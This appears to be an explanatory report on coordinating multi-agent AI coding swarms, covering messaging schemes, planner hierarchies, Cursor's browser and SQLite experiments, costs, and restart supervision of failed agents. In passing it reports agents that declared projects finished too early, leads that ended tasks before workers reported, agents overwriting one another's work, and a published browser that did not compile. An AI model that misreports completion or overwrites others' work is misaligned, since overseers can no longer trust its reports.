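Larger teams may have more trouble coordinating. In a small CooperBench experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual results were lower, which fits with coordination getting harder as teams grow.

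### Would interrupts, required replies or typed messages help?

Faster delivery helped in a test where agents only had to share information. *AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) had four Claude Code agents answer difficult questions about large codebases. In one version, agents had to stop working to listen for messages, so they stayed silent while investigating. In the other, a background program watched the mailbox and showed agents new messages between steps. The background program raised the share of questions answered completely from 51.6% to 62.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 39.5% to 50.8% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and cost about a quarter more.

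In one run with background messages, an agent turned on a server's detailed logs and shared them with the team. When agents had to stop to listen for messages, two of them considered using those logs, but neither told the others. The new version also told agents to report discoveries at once, so the benefit didn't come only from faster delivery. The benchmark also didn't let agents edit the code, so they never had to decide who would change a function. CooperBench's agents had to decide this, and prompt delivery wasn't enough for them.

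Interrupting a message too early can lead agents to send more messages. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) presents HANDRAISER, which learns when a listening agent should cut off a message. It reduced token use without lowering success. On a meeting-scheduling task, another method interrupted during the first part of a message 87.6% of the time. The listener missed important information, and the average number of messages rose from 11.5 to 15.0.

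Asking agents to confirm their plans produces more agreements, but not necessarily better code. In ParallACT, prompts for synchronized messages raised the share of contradictory conversations that reached an agreement from 46% to 72%. When agents exchanged messages through a shared file, the success rate rose only from 20% to 22%. The agents could still ignore the prompt or edit the same code after agreeing.

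Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, move part of this responsibility to the harness. Their agents can't send free messages. They record information in fixed formats, and the harness acts on it:

1. An agent records a finding, such as "getUserProfile returns None for a missing user", along with the code it concerns. The harness shows it to other agents when they open that code.
2. An agent that will write a module declares its interface, including the names of functions and what they accept and return. The harness creates placeholders so that others can start using the module.
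3. When the agent submits the module, a program compares it with the declaration and rejects it if it finds a mismatch.
4. If the agent changes the declaration, the harness prevents affected agents from finishing until they have read the new version and confirmed which parts they use.

The comparison team had the same plan, assignments and shared workspace but used free messages. Over three benchmarks of building whole programs, the structured system improved the average test pass rate by 28.2% over that team and took 16.5% less time. It improved on a single agent by only 10.6%, so the team with free messages did worse than one agent. These figures are for the whole system and don't show how much the required rereading contributed.

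A required acknowledgement proves that an agent has received a new agreement, but not that it has updated its code. Checks on the form of an interface could miss a change of unit, such as the earlier one from dollars to cents, so the combined program still needs tests.

Another approach controls the order of messages. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) let a programmer specify which agent sends what kind of message to which other agent, and when. Their software turns this plan into a program for each agent and guarantees that the agents won't deadlock, whatever the models write. A model can still put false information into a message of the right type. The programmer also has to know in advance which conversations the agents will need, unless a model plans them during the run. The paper illustrates the method with agents agreeing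 on a diagnosis rather than coding in parallel.

### Taking turns instead

In ParallACT's simplest alternative to messaging, one agent finished its task and the second started from the resulting code. For Opus, this raised success on contradictory pairs from 16% to 54% while using almost the same number of tokens as working in parallel. The second agent could read the first agent's change instead of a description of it, and the code didn't change while it worked.

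The order could matter. On contradictory pairs, the open-weight agents succeeded 60% of the time in one order and 46% in the other. Giving each agent a second turn raised costs considerably without improving results.

Mediratta and colleagues found that agents preserved less of each other's work when they could see who had made which edits, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The next agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines in 30% of hand-offs with the edit history, compared with 15% without it. Judging from the transcripts, agents with the history often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. A note explaining the purpose of the earlier change might prevent this mistake, but the experiment didn't test one.

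Taking turns is practical for two agents, but the waiting time grows with every agent that joins. If a hundred tasks take half an hour each, agents working in parallel could finish them in half an hour plus merging time, while agents taking turns would need 50 hours. A swarm could save time by making only conflicting tasks wait. The strict version of Claim Plane used this approach, but its agents still ended up taking turns in nearly every run.

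## Do planners and workers do better than a group of equals?

Agents have less to negotiate if one of them decides in advance who does what. Cursor tried this after its agents, working as equals, spent most of their time waiting for locks and avoided hard tasks. It went through three hierarchical designs, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes what went wrong with the first two.

### One planner and one executor

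In the first of these designs, a planner wrote down the approach and the results the agents had to deliver. An executor was solely responsible for completing the plan and started workers for individual tasks. When the executor finished, a separate judge agent decided whether the project needed another round. Hard tasks now had an owner, and each worker could concentrate on one task.

But a round lasted as long as its slowest worker. Lin gives no figures, so here is a simple model of the time this can waste. Suppose that each of N workers does one task per round, and that task times follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The slowest worker then takes on average

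m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N)

If workers take ten minutes on average, a round with ten workers lasts about 29 minutes and a round with a hundred lasts about 52, so the average worker in the larger team is idle for four fifths of the round. The plan was also too rigid. When agents found a problem partway through a round, the plan didn't change until the next one, and some agents kept working in the wrong direction.

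Cursor then removed the planner and let the executor plan while the work went on. It could start tasks at any time without waiting for all the workers. To keep their information current, agents had to rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and they summarized their conversations when these got too long. Cursor also removed the judge, because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

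The new executor soon behaved erratically. It slept at random times, wrote code itself, would create only a few narrow tasks, failed to merge its workers' changes properly and declared the project finished too early. Lin blames the number of duties given to one agent: planning, exploring, researching, assigning tasks, checking on workers, reviewing code, editing it, merging results and deciding when to stop.

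This is plausible, but Lin doesn't report a test that removed duties one at a time. Samway and colleagues saw similar behavior in lead agents that could keep working while their workers ran. These leads often acted on partial results or ended the task before their workers had finished. With minimal instructions, their teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose leads had to wait. Telling the leads to collect every report before proceeding closed the gap, so better instructions might have fixed some of the executor's faults too.

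### A tree of planners

Cursor's third design separates planning from coding. On the browser project, it could work like this:

1. A root planner reads the user's instructions and the current code, and creates tasks. It writes no code and doesn't know which agents take its tasks.
2. It gives a large area, such as page layout, to a subplanner, which can start subplanners of its own.
3. A worker takes one task, such as calculating the width of table columns, and does it in its own copy of the repository. It doesn't communicate with other workers and knows nothing about the rest of the system.
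4. When it is done, the worker writes a single handoff, which describes its changes, its findings, and any concerns or departures from the task.
5. The harness sends the handoff to the planner that created the task. The planner fetches the latest code and creates new tasks. A planner that considers its area finished still receives handoffs and can start planning again.

With this design, nobody has to wait for the slowest worker, and each subplanner deals with only one area. It also reduces the number of agents that need to inform each other. Three hundred agents form 44,850 pairs, but a tree connects them with 299 links. The drawback is that two workers in different branches can't warn each other about a clash. The information has to go up to a planner that oversees both, and then down again.

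Small teams seem to lose little when workers don't talk to each other. Samway and colleagues gave every agent a tool for messaging any other running agent. In teams of the strongest model, 84% of messages went to the lead and only 4% went between workers. The tool didn't measurably improve the two stronger models' scores, and it lowered the weakest model's score by 4.4 to 7.1 points. But these teams had about five workers, and their lead could still keep track of the whole project.

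In January, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* still described a judge at the end of each cycle, and its future work included waking planners after their tasks finish. The version that built the browser may therefore have differed from the one described above.

### Why Cursor accepted broken code

Cursor had also added an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all work and merged it, so that workers would not all try to merge at once. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to send their work through it. At the swarm's peak of about 1,000 commits per hour, a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Lin's team removed it and let workers resolve their own conflicts.

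The team also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, a typo or a changed function could stall the whole swarm, because workers abandoned their tasks to fix the error and many overwrote each other's fixes. Without the rule, workers could continue their tasks and rely on the agent responsible to fix the error soon. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant.

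A small, steady error rate can still mean that the program almost never compiles. Suppose agents make 1,000 commits per hour, one in a hundred breaks the build, and each break takes half an hour to repair. On average, 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 breaks are then open at any time. If breaks occur independently, the probability that none is open and the program compiles is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Lin concludes that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it before release.

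### What outsiders found in the browser

The browser, FastRender, was the main test of this approach. According to Lin, the agents worked for about a week, made 10 million tool calls and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

Two days after Lin's post, a pseudonymous developer, embedding-shapes, tried to build the published code. The resulting critique, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), reported 34 compiler errors, 94 warnings, and no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 commits. The project had also merged recent changes that had failed automatic checks.

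These findings fit Cursor's decision to tolerate errors. They show that Cursor published the code without a working version, and its post gave no build instructions. The browser may still have compiled at some point, since 100 commits cover only six minutes of work at the peak rate.

Other people did get the browser to run. Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* reports that some developers compiled it after making fixes or getting revised instructions. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) mentions trying it and taking screenshots in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. In an online discussion that embedding-shape started, another participant reported that somebody had got it to compile after two hours of repairs, but that some pages took a minute to load.

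Some people also questioned how much of the browser the agents had written from scratch. Lin acknowledges that the agents used some libraries they could have written themselves, and says a later run had explicit rules against this. In that run, the agents split the code into many independent packages. The repository was badly broken at first, but Lin reports the agents had it close to working within a few days. Compiling also took much less time, which matters because hundreds of agents compiling at once had overloaded the machine's disk.

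Cursor didn't compare the swarm with a single agent, but a developer called embedding-shapes tried something close to it. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this developer guided one Codex agent for three days as it wrote a browser in 20,000 lines of Rust. The browser displayed web pages without using any outside Rust packages. Willison puts the swarm's browser at about 1.6 million lines. The two projects aren't equivalent, because a person steered the single agent and Cursor's browser also had its own JavaScript engine. Still, most of the swarm's code was apparently unnecessary for displaying a simple page.

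### Owners for decisions, files and conflicts

By July 2026, Cursor had built a new version of the swarm. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes the swarm's own version control system, which replaced Git and peaked at around 1,000 commits per second. Every change passes through this system, so collisions show up there first, and Cursor built several of its remedies for them into the system.

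Some of the worst collisions were between designs, because two planners working without information about each other could build the same component in different ways. Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. This applies the same principle as giving disputed code a single owner, which was associated with better results in the tests by Mediratta and colleagues. But Cursor's rule is only an instruction in a prompt, so a planner can still overlook a shared question.

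Planners that do know about each other can disagree, so agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a reference to its document, and the compiler checks the reference. Lin doesn't show an example, but it might work like this:

1. One planner writes a document that stores dates as text. Another, in a different branch, writes one that stores them as numbers.
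2. Workers in each branch write code that refers to their own planner's document.
3. An agent called the reconciler notices the contradiction and merges the two documents into one that uses numbers.
4. References to the text version no longer compile. The agents working on that code get an error, read the new document and change the code.

An outdated assumption, which usually goes unnoticed, becomes a build error. But the compiler can only check that the reference is valid, so if an agent updates the reference and leaves the old code unchanged, the program may compile and still be wrong.

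Cursor added a neutral agent that resolves merge conflicts for the agents involved. In January, Lin wrote that Cursor had removed the integrator because workers "were already capable of handling conflicts themselves." In July, Lin wrote that workers are "bad at this" and either overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. This may be partly because the newer swarm often used cheaper models as workers, or the larger number of conflicts may have exposed an existing weakness. The neutral agent shouldn't become a bottleneck like the integrator, since it handles only changes that conflict.

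Cursor's other remedies deal with large files, core code, mistakes and repeated discoveries:

- **Overgrown files.** Many agents add a little code to the same popular file, and nobody is responsible for keeping it small. A worker can now flag such a file. The system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into modules.
- **Untouched core code.** Agents avoid changing central code even when it needs to change, which Lin attributes to their experience in projects with human owners. An agent may now break such code deliberately and leave a comment with the reason. Everything that depends on the old version stops compiling, and each agent that gets an error reads the comment and adapts its own part.
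- **Varied reviewers.** Some review agents see a worker's full record, some see only its output, and others see only the codebase. They also use different models. If two reviewers each miss 30% of mistakes and their misses are independent, both miss only 9%. If they have the same blind spots, the second adds nothing.
- **A shared guide.** The agents maintain a folder of notes called the Field Guide, and the harness puts its index into every new agent's context. A limit on the number of lines forces them to choose what to keep, and they are supposed to record surprises that would otherwise cost the next agent time.

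Lin gives no figures for how much each of these contributed. The reviews are supposed to be a major reason for the quality of the code, and the Field Guide is an early experiment with "promising results".

### Rebuilding SQLite

To test the changes, Cursor had the old and new swarms build the database SQLite in Rust, using the same models and amount of time. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy or internet access. Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents about it. Afterwards, people checked the code and records for cheating.

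Cursor ran both swarms with four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All four new runs later reached 100%. With Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker, the new swarm reached 80% in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one less than two hours in.

| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
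|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before the pause | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old swarm had about one conflict per commit. If the new swarm kept its pace for four hours, it made about 1,900 commits and could have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. Much of the drop in conflicts may therefore have come from making far fewer commits. The new swarm also averaged only about one commit every seven seconds, so it did not need a system that can handle 1,000 per second. Avoiding duplicate work probably mattered more than faster version control.

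The new swarm also used much less code for the database engine. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker, both swarms eventually passed the whole suite, but the old one used 64,305 lines and the new one used 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the old swarm reached 97% with 19,013 lines and the new one reached 100% with 4,645. In both combinations, the old design left four to six times as much code to maintain for nearly the same score.

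### Does a strong planner make cheap workers good enough?

Lin argues that only a few steps need an expensive model, mainly dividing the work and making design decisions. Once a strong planner has written detailed instructions, cheap workers can follow them. The table gives Lin's costs for the new swarm; the two middle figures come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

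| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. They cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the run with Opus as planner. In total, the GPT-5.5 run cost 7.9 times as much as the Opus run, mostly because it used 5.7 times as many tokens (14.7 billion compared with 2.6 billion, according to The Decoder). Its average price per token was only about 1.4 times as high. The Decoder nevertheless attributes the difference in worker costs almost entirely to the price of the models.

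The choice of planner affected how much work the workers had to do. Fable 5's tokens cost about twice as much as Opus's, but it used so few of them that planning cost slightly less. However, the workers used several times as many tokens under Fable 5 as under Opus, and the whole run cost two thirds more.

Samway and colleagues only partly agree with Lin about cheap workers. Cheap explorers worked well in their tests, but when GPT-5.6 Luna workers wrote the code for a GPT-5.6 Sol lead, the team scored below a single Sol agent and cost more. Composer 2.5 may be better at coding than Luna, since The Decoder reports that it matches GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. If so, Cursor's result shows that a cheap model can be good at coding, but it doesn't show that detailed instructions can make up for a weak worker.

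The studies' findings about the planner are more consistent. Replacing a Luna lead with GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model, while keeping the same Luna workers raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4%. A Terra lead with Luna workers still scored 10.3% lower than Sol working alone.

### How much does the SQLite test prove?

The SQLite test compares two hierarchical swarms, so it doesn't directly show whether a hierarchy does better than a group of equals. It also doesn't show which remedy helped, because Cursor changed the version control system, prompts, reviews and conflict handling all at once. Lin had written in January that prompts matter more than the harness or the models, so the new prompts alone could account for some of the improvement.

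Cursor also chose a single task, one the old swarm had already struggled with. A database with a detailed manual and exact answers is easier to divide and check than most software. The suite compares query results, so a perfect score is little evidence of speed or of whether data survives a crash. Lin warns against reading too much into scores at any one moment, because some runs built broad foundations and scored low for hours before a late jump.

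The comparison leaves out one model that did badly. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the swarm got into "runaway spirals" with it, and there was no time to adjust the prompts. The company therefore used GPT-5.5 instead. The claim that the new swarm did better with every combination of models applies only to the four that Lin reports. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells swarms and makes Composer 2.5, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. (SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, recently bought Cursor's parent company.)

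There is no formal score for a single agent either. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", for $5,153 and $20,057, but graded these runs only informally. The runs may not have used single agents, because Lin calls the code from the Opus run "the swarm's output", which suggests a swarm that used one model for every role. A single agent's score would be a useful comparison because teams did only slightly better than single agents in the tests by Lyu and colleagues.

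### Central and decentral teams with equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* comes closer to a fair comparison because it gave every kind of team the same instructions, tools and total number of steps. In a centralized team, one agent divided the work among the others and checked their results over several rounds. In a decentralized team, all agents discussed the problem until they reached a consensus. The paper tested up to nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the average success rates.

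| Task | One agent | Central team | Decentral team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing issues in code (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The centralized team did better than the decentralized one on two of the five tasks and worse on three. On code, the two teams differed by 1.2 points, which is too small to mean much. Eight models each tried 20 issues with each kind of team, so the difference is about two issues out of 160. A single agent did slightly better than either team. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, centralized teams succeeded 27.8% of the time and a single agent 34.4%.

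The clearest argument for a central agent is that it can catch mistakes before they spread. The paper uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factor was 4.4 for centralized teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams and 17.2 for agents that never communicated. But the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the factor didn't significantly predict success after the researchers controlled for other measurements.

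A single agent's success rate was a better predictor. When it was above about 45%, additional agents were unlikely to help. In the published version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this threshold a practical rule for choosing a system "rather than a universal scaling principle". The rule would favor a team for a project like Cursor's browser, where one agent kept losing track, and a single agent for ordinary repairs.

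These teams were very different from Cursor's, though. They had at most four agents, and the decentralized ones debated a shared problem instead of dividing up a codebase. The experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues was closer to Cursor's setup in this respect. Work went faster when tasks were assigned than when agents chose their own, but a program rather than a model assigned them.

Two studies of tasks other than coding found advantages to less central control. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared eight ways of coordinating agents over 25,000 tasks. The best one fixed the order of the agents' turns but let each agent choose its own role. It beat central control by 14% and fully autonomous teams by 44%, which implies that central control beat full autonomy by about 26%. Less capable models did better with a rigid structure.

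*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two teams that were identical except that in one, a manager could send work back for revision. Both teams wrote reports on each of 43 laptops. The team with revisions used 51.5% more tokens, and a panel of models rated its reports slightly lower for usefulness, at 4.62 out of 5 instead of 4.72. Its first drafts had been about as good as the other team's reports, but the final versions contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could".

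Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps only when the manager can verify the work. Their experiment supports the claim that authority doesn't help when the manager can't verify the work. It can't show that authority helps with verifiable work, because both kinds of team already scored near the top of the scale on the facts that a program could check. If they are right, a manager should be more useful in coding, where it can run tests before sending work back.

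### A thousand equal agents

The strongest evidence against the need for planners comes from Microsoft's *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which ran up to 1,024 equal agents without a central planner. The agents all used GPT-5.6 Sol, had identical prompts except for their names, and had six hours to rebuild programs from ProgramBench.

They coordinated through a shared board that agents could add to but not edit. An agent's work went through this cycle:

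1. It ran the original program, read the board and chose an area to work on.
2. It posted a claim. If another agent was already working on the same thing, they settled the matter by direct message.
3. It wrote the code in its own branch and compared the result with the original program.
4. It merged its work into the main branch. If there was a conflict, it fetched the latest version, resolved the conflict and tested again.
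5. It posted a summary of what it had changed, with evidence that the change worked, and chose its next area.

Agents also posted facts they had confirmed and ideas that had failed, so that others wouldn't repeat the work. Most entries were limited to 100 characters. The harness showed recent entries to every agent at the start of each turn and added new ones to the results of certain tool calls, so agents didn't have to remember to check for them. The idea comes from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), which argues that a main agent wastes time waiting for its subagents and passing on their progress.

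| Agents | Tests passed, average of the five hardest programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

Unlike Cursor's equals, these agents kept making progress on hard programs. The gains were expensive, since the teams had equal time but not equal budgets. On pandoc, a document converter, going from 128 agents to 1,024 added only about 4 points. Zhan and colleagues didn't test a hierarchical team, so a team with planners might have done better with the same number of agents.

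Several differences could explain why a group of equals worked here and failed at Cursor. Agents could add a line to the board without a lock, so they didn't have to wait for each other. Any agent could find a clear task by comparing its program with the original, much as Carlini's agents could with their test suites. The harness also started agents one at a time, 30 seconds apart for the first hour and 3 seconds apart after that, so that they wouldn't all claim the same areas. The model was also several months newer than the ones Cursor had used. Dochkina's finding that weaker models need more structure fits this last explanation.

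The agents didn't stay entirely equal. In the group of 128, they began choosing reviewers with relevant experience and handing difficult merges to another agent. With 1,024 agents, several specialized in merging. An agent with finished work could ask a few of these integrators for help, accept the first valid reply and cancel the other requests. Cursor had removed its single integrator because all work had to pass through it, but here an agent could use any free integrator.

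## Can a failed agent simply be restarted?

The larger a swarm is, the more often one of its agents fails. If each agent has a 1% chance of hanging in any hour, a swarm of 1,000 loses about ten agents an hour, too many for a person to handle by hand. Erlang, a programming language that began in the telephone industry, deals with failing processes by letting them die and starting new ones. Several recent agent systems copy this method. It works well for agents that crash or get stuck, but not for an agent that finishes normally and submits wrong code, because nothing triggers the harness to restart it.

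### Supervision in Erlang

Erlang processes are actors, so a failing process can't corrupt another's memory. When a process dies, the runtime sends an exit signal with the reason to every process linked to it. One of these is usually a supervisor, which does none of the program's own work. It starts child processes, waits for exit signals and restarts children according to fixed rules from OTP, Erlang's standard set of libraries.

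Suppose a supervisor starts three children in order: a database connection, a cache that uses the connection, and a web server that uses the cache. If the cache crashes, the strategy the programmer chose determines which children the supervisor restarts.

| Strategy | What the supervisor restarts | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one | The cache | The children don't depend on each other |
| Rest-for-one | The cache and the web server | Later children depend on earlier ones |
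| One-for-all | All three | The children share state that has to match |

The programmer also sets a restart limit, such as three restarts in a minute. If the restarts exceed this limit, the supervisor stops the whole group and exits. Its own supervisor receives the exit signal and can restart a larger part of the program. If the failures continue, this repeats at each higher level until a restart removes the cause or the whole program stops.

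Supervisors also have to stop processes safely. *Supervision Without Blocking* (Uwejan and Dogdu, 2026) explains that when a child misses its shutdown deadline, an OTP supervisor kills it with a signal the child can't block. The supervisor also finishes dealing with each death before it handles anything else. Uwejan and Dogdu found 24 kinds of defect in imitations of OTP, a third of which came from abandoning this rule. In one case, a late report of an old process's death could make the supervisor treat the healthy replacement as dead. Numbering each new process prevents this, much as a fencing token does for locks.

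An Erlang supervisor doesn't evaluate the work it supervises, so it can't misjudge it. In agent frameworks, however, a "supervisor" is usually a language model that plans and delegates, like Cursor's planners. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) uses the word for a model that corrects other agents while they work. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a simple program calls this model when it detects an error, repetition or an overlong tool result. The model may intervene at most twice per subtask, to prevent an endless loop with an agent that doesn't respond.

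### A worker that hangs halfway

Suppose a worker agent is changing a shop's software to store prices in cents instead of dollars. It has to edit six files, multiply every price in a shared test database by 100, and open a pull request. It edits three files, runs the database command, and stops responding.

The harness can see whether the agent's process is running and when it last produced output. Symphony, an orchestrator from OpenAI, gives each open ticket in an issue tracker its own agent. Under the specification published in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), it kills an agent by default after five minutes without an event. But silence alone doesn't distinguish a stuck agent from one waiting on a test run that reports nothing for six minutes.

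The harness can also miss a real failure. *Dog Infrastructure*, the design document of another orchestrator, Gas Town, warns that terminal sessions can stay open after the agent inside has died. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a lost connection can make a tool call fail even though the agent's turn completes.

Once the harness marks an agent as stuck, it should stop that agent and every command the agent started. Otherwise, a leftover script might keep changing files while the replacement agent works.

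Three of the six files now use cents, while the other three still use dollars. Resetting all six to the last commit gives the new agent a consistent starting point but discards work. If the harness keeps the edits, the new agent has to work out which ones are complete. Symphony reuses the ticket's folder for the next attempt. Gas Town also keeps a crashed worker's branch and uncommitted edits for the session that replaces it, according to its *Polecat Lifecycle and Patrol Coordination*.

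The database is more dangerous because the command isn't idempotent, meaning that running it twice has a different effect from running it once. The first run changed a price of $5, stored as 5, to 500, and a second would change it to 50,000.

| Action | Safe to repeat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a file's contents with a given text | Yes | The file ends up the same |
| Run tests that clean up after themselves | Yes | Nothing lasting changes |
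| Add a line to the end of a file | No | The line appears twice |
| Multiply stored prices by 100 | No | Prices become 100 times too high |
| Open a pull request | No | The project gets a duplicate, unless the harness looks for an existing one |

Oxide, a company that makes servers, requires every step in its multi-step operations to be idempotent. A repeated step must either detect that its work is already done or make a change that has no further effect. For the shop, the agent could write the converted prices to a new column and leave the old one unchanged. For outside services, the harness can attach an idempotency key, a unique number that lets the service recognize a repeated request.

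The harness may not even be able to tell whether the database command ran. *L3M* (2026) points out that carrying out an action and recording its result are two operations, and a crash can come between them. Repeating the command could multiply the prices twice, but skipping it could leave them in dollars. The safe solution is reconciliation, in which the harness checks the database before repeating or skipping the command.

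Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these precautions by interrupting agents' tool calls in ten ways. In 200 cases where the system crashed and tried again, each of the simpler setups repeated 117 actions, while the setup with all the precautions repeated none. Without reconciliation, the system also repeated no actions, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed an action, it couldn't tell whether the action had taken place. The experiments used recorded model responses, so they don't cover cases where a restarted model chooses a different action.

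### Resuming from a log

Durable execution lets an ordinary program continue after a crash without redoing finished steps. Vanlightly (2025) gives the example of a function that responds to a bad login by blocking the account and sending a warning email. The system logs the result of each step. If the machine crashes after the account is blocked, the system reruns the function from the top. At the blocking step it returns the saved result instead of repeating the action, and then it sends the email.

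This works because the function makes the same choices whenever it gets the same results. An agent may not, because its model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns. An agent that repeats each choice 90% of the time would repeat a twenty-step path only 12% of the time. *LogAct* (2026) adds that durable execution also relies on programmers to define in advance how to undo each action, which they can't do for actions a model devises while running.

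Protection against repeated actions can fail if the replacement agent takes a different approach from the first. Suppose it creates a new column and fills it with 100 times the old price. The old column already holds cents, so the new prices are 100 times too high. The idempotency key doesn't stop this command because it belonged to a different one.

The harness can avoid this by recording the model's responses too. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that saves every model response and tool result. To return to an earlier step, the system feeds the saved responses and results to the program, restores the files from a commit, and calls the model only once it reaches that step. It restores only tracked files, so the database would keep its multiplied prices.

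Exact replay suits a machine that lost power. It helps less when an agent got stuck because its context was full of failed attempts, because replay can restore those too. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests giving a fresh agent a record of its predecessor's partial changes and letting it work out how to continue. The paper does not evaluate this proposal, and it leaves open whether a harness can save an agent's context in the middle of its reasoning.

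Gas Town, which the programmer Steve Yegge created, can instead store the completed steps of a task. According to Gas Town's *Molecules*, a new session then resumes from the last completed step. Storing steps is optional because storing every step added about 6,000 database rows a day, compared with about 400 when steps were not stored.

Gas Town's *Towers of Hanoi Demo* presents a puzzle with a fixed list of moves as proof that different sessions can reach the same outcome after a crash. A ten-disk puzzle has 1,023 moves and takes an estimated two minutes, or about a tenth of a second per move, which leaves a model little time to make decisions. The demo therefore tests Gas Town's record-keeping more than its ability to recover unfinished programming work.

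### Failures without an exit signal

A restart helps if the next attempt is likely to go differently. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) recommends retrying after a temporary fault, such as a tool timeout, but not after one that will recur, such as a missing permission. For muddled agents, Zhu recommends a clean restart with a narrower task and outside evidence of what went wrong. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' earlier finding that fresh sessions sometimes overtake an agent that keeps its old conversation.

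Symphony limits an agent to 20 turns by default before starting a new session. frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, written by the orchestrator's developer, explains that the existing context can otherwise keep a model stuck forever.

Suppose 30% of attempts fail at random and the harness detects every failure. After three attempts, 2.7% of tasks are still unfinished. But if 10% of tasks have instructions that the model misreads every time, restarting can't bring the failure rate below 10% until someone changes those instructions. In Symphony, the developer edits the ticket and moves it to a state called "Rework", in which the agent has instructions to start over and avoid its old approach.

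Most of these calculations also assume that the harness detects the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, with AI tools helping to label them. Errors usually entered early, as bad decisions or invented facts about the task. The systems detected a problem in a third of the runs, but their response never removed the faulty state. Checkpoints would have helped in few of these cases, because a checkpoint saved after an unnoticed error contains the error too.

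For this kind of failure, the harness needs a substitute for the exit signal. A compiler can provide one when code is malformed. *Wactorz* (2026) is a system whose agents run code written by a model. After repeated runtime errors, the system sends the code and the error report back to the model for repair. If the code doesn't compile, the system tells the user and doesn't restart the agent, since the same code would fail again.

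Kizito (2026) builds a similar check into Turn, a programming language for agents. A program declares the form of the answer it needs, and Turn checks the model's answer against that form but doesn't check whether the values are correct. If the form is wrong, Turn calls the model again, up to three times by default, and then reports an error that the program can handle.

Tests can detect only the wrong values they cover. Suppose 30% of attempts produce wrong code and the tests catch 80% of it. If the harness restarts the agent until the tests pass, the share of wrong code it accepts falls from 30% to 0.06 / (0.70 + 0.06), or about 8%. More restarts don't lower that figure, because the remaining mistakes are ones the tests miss.

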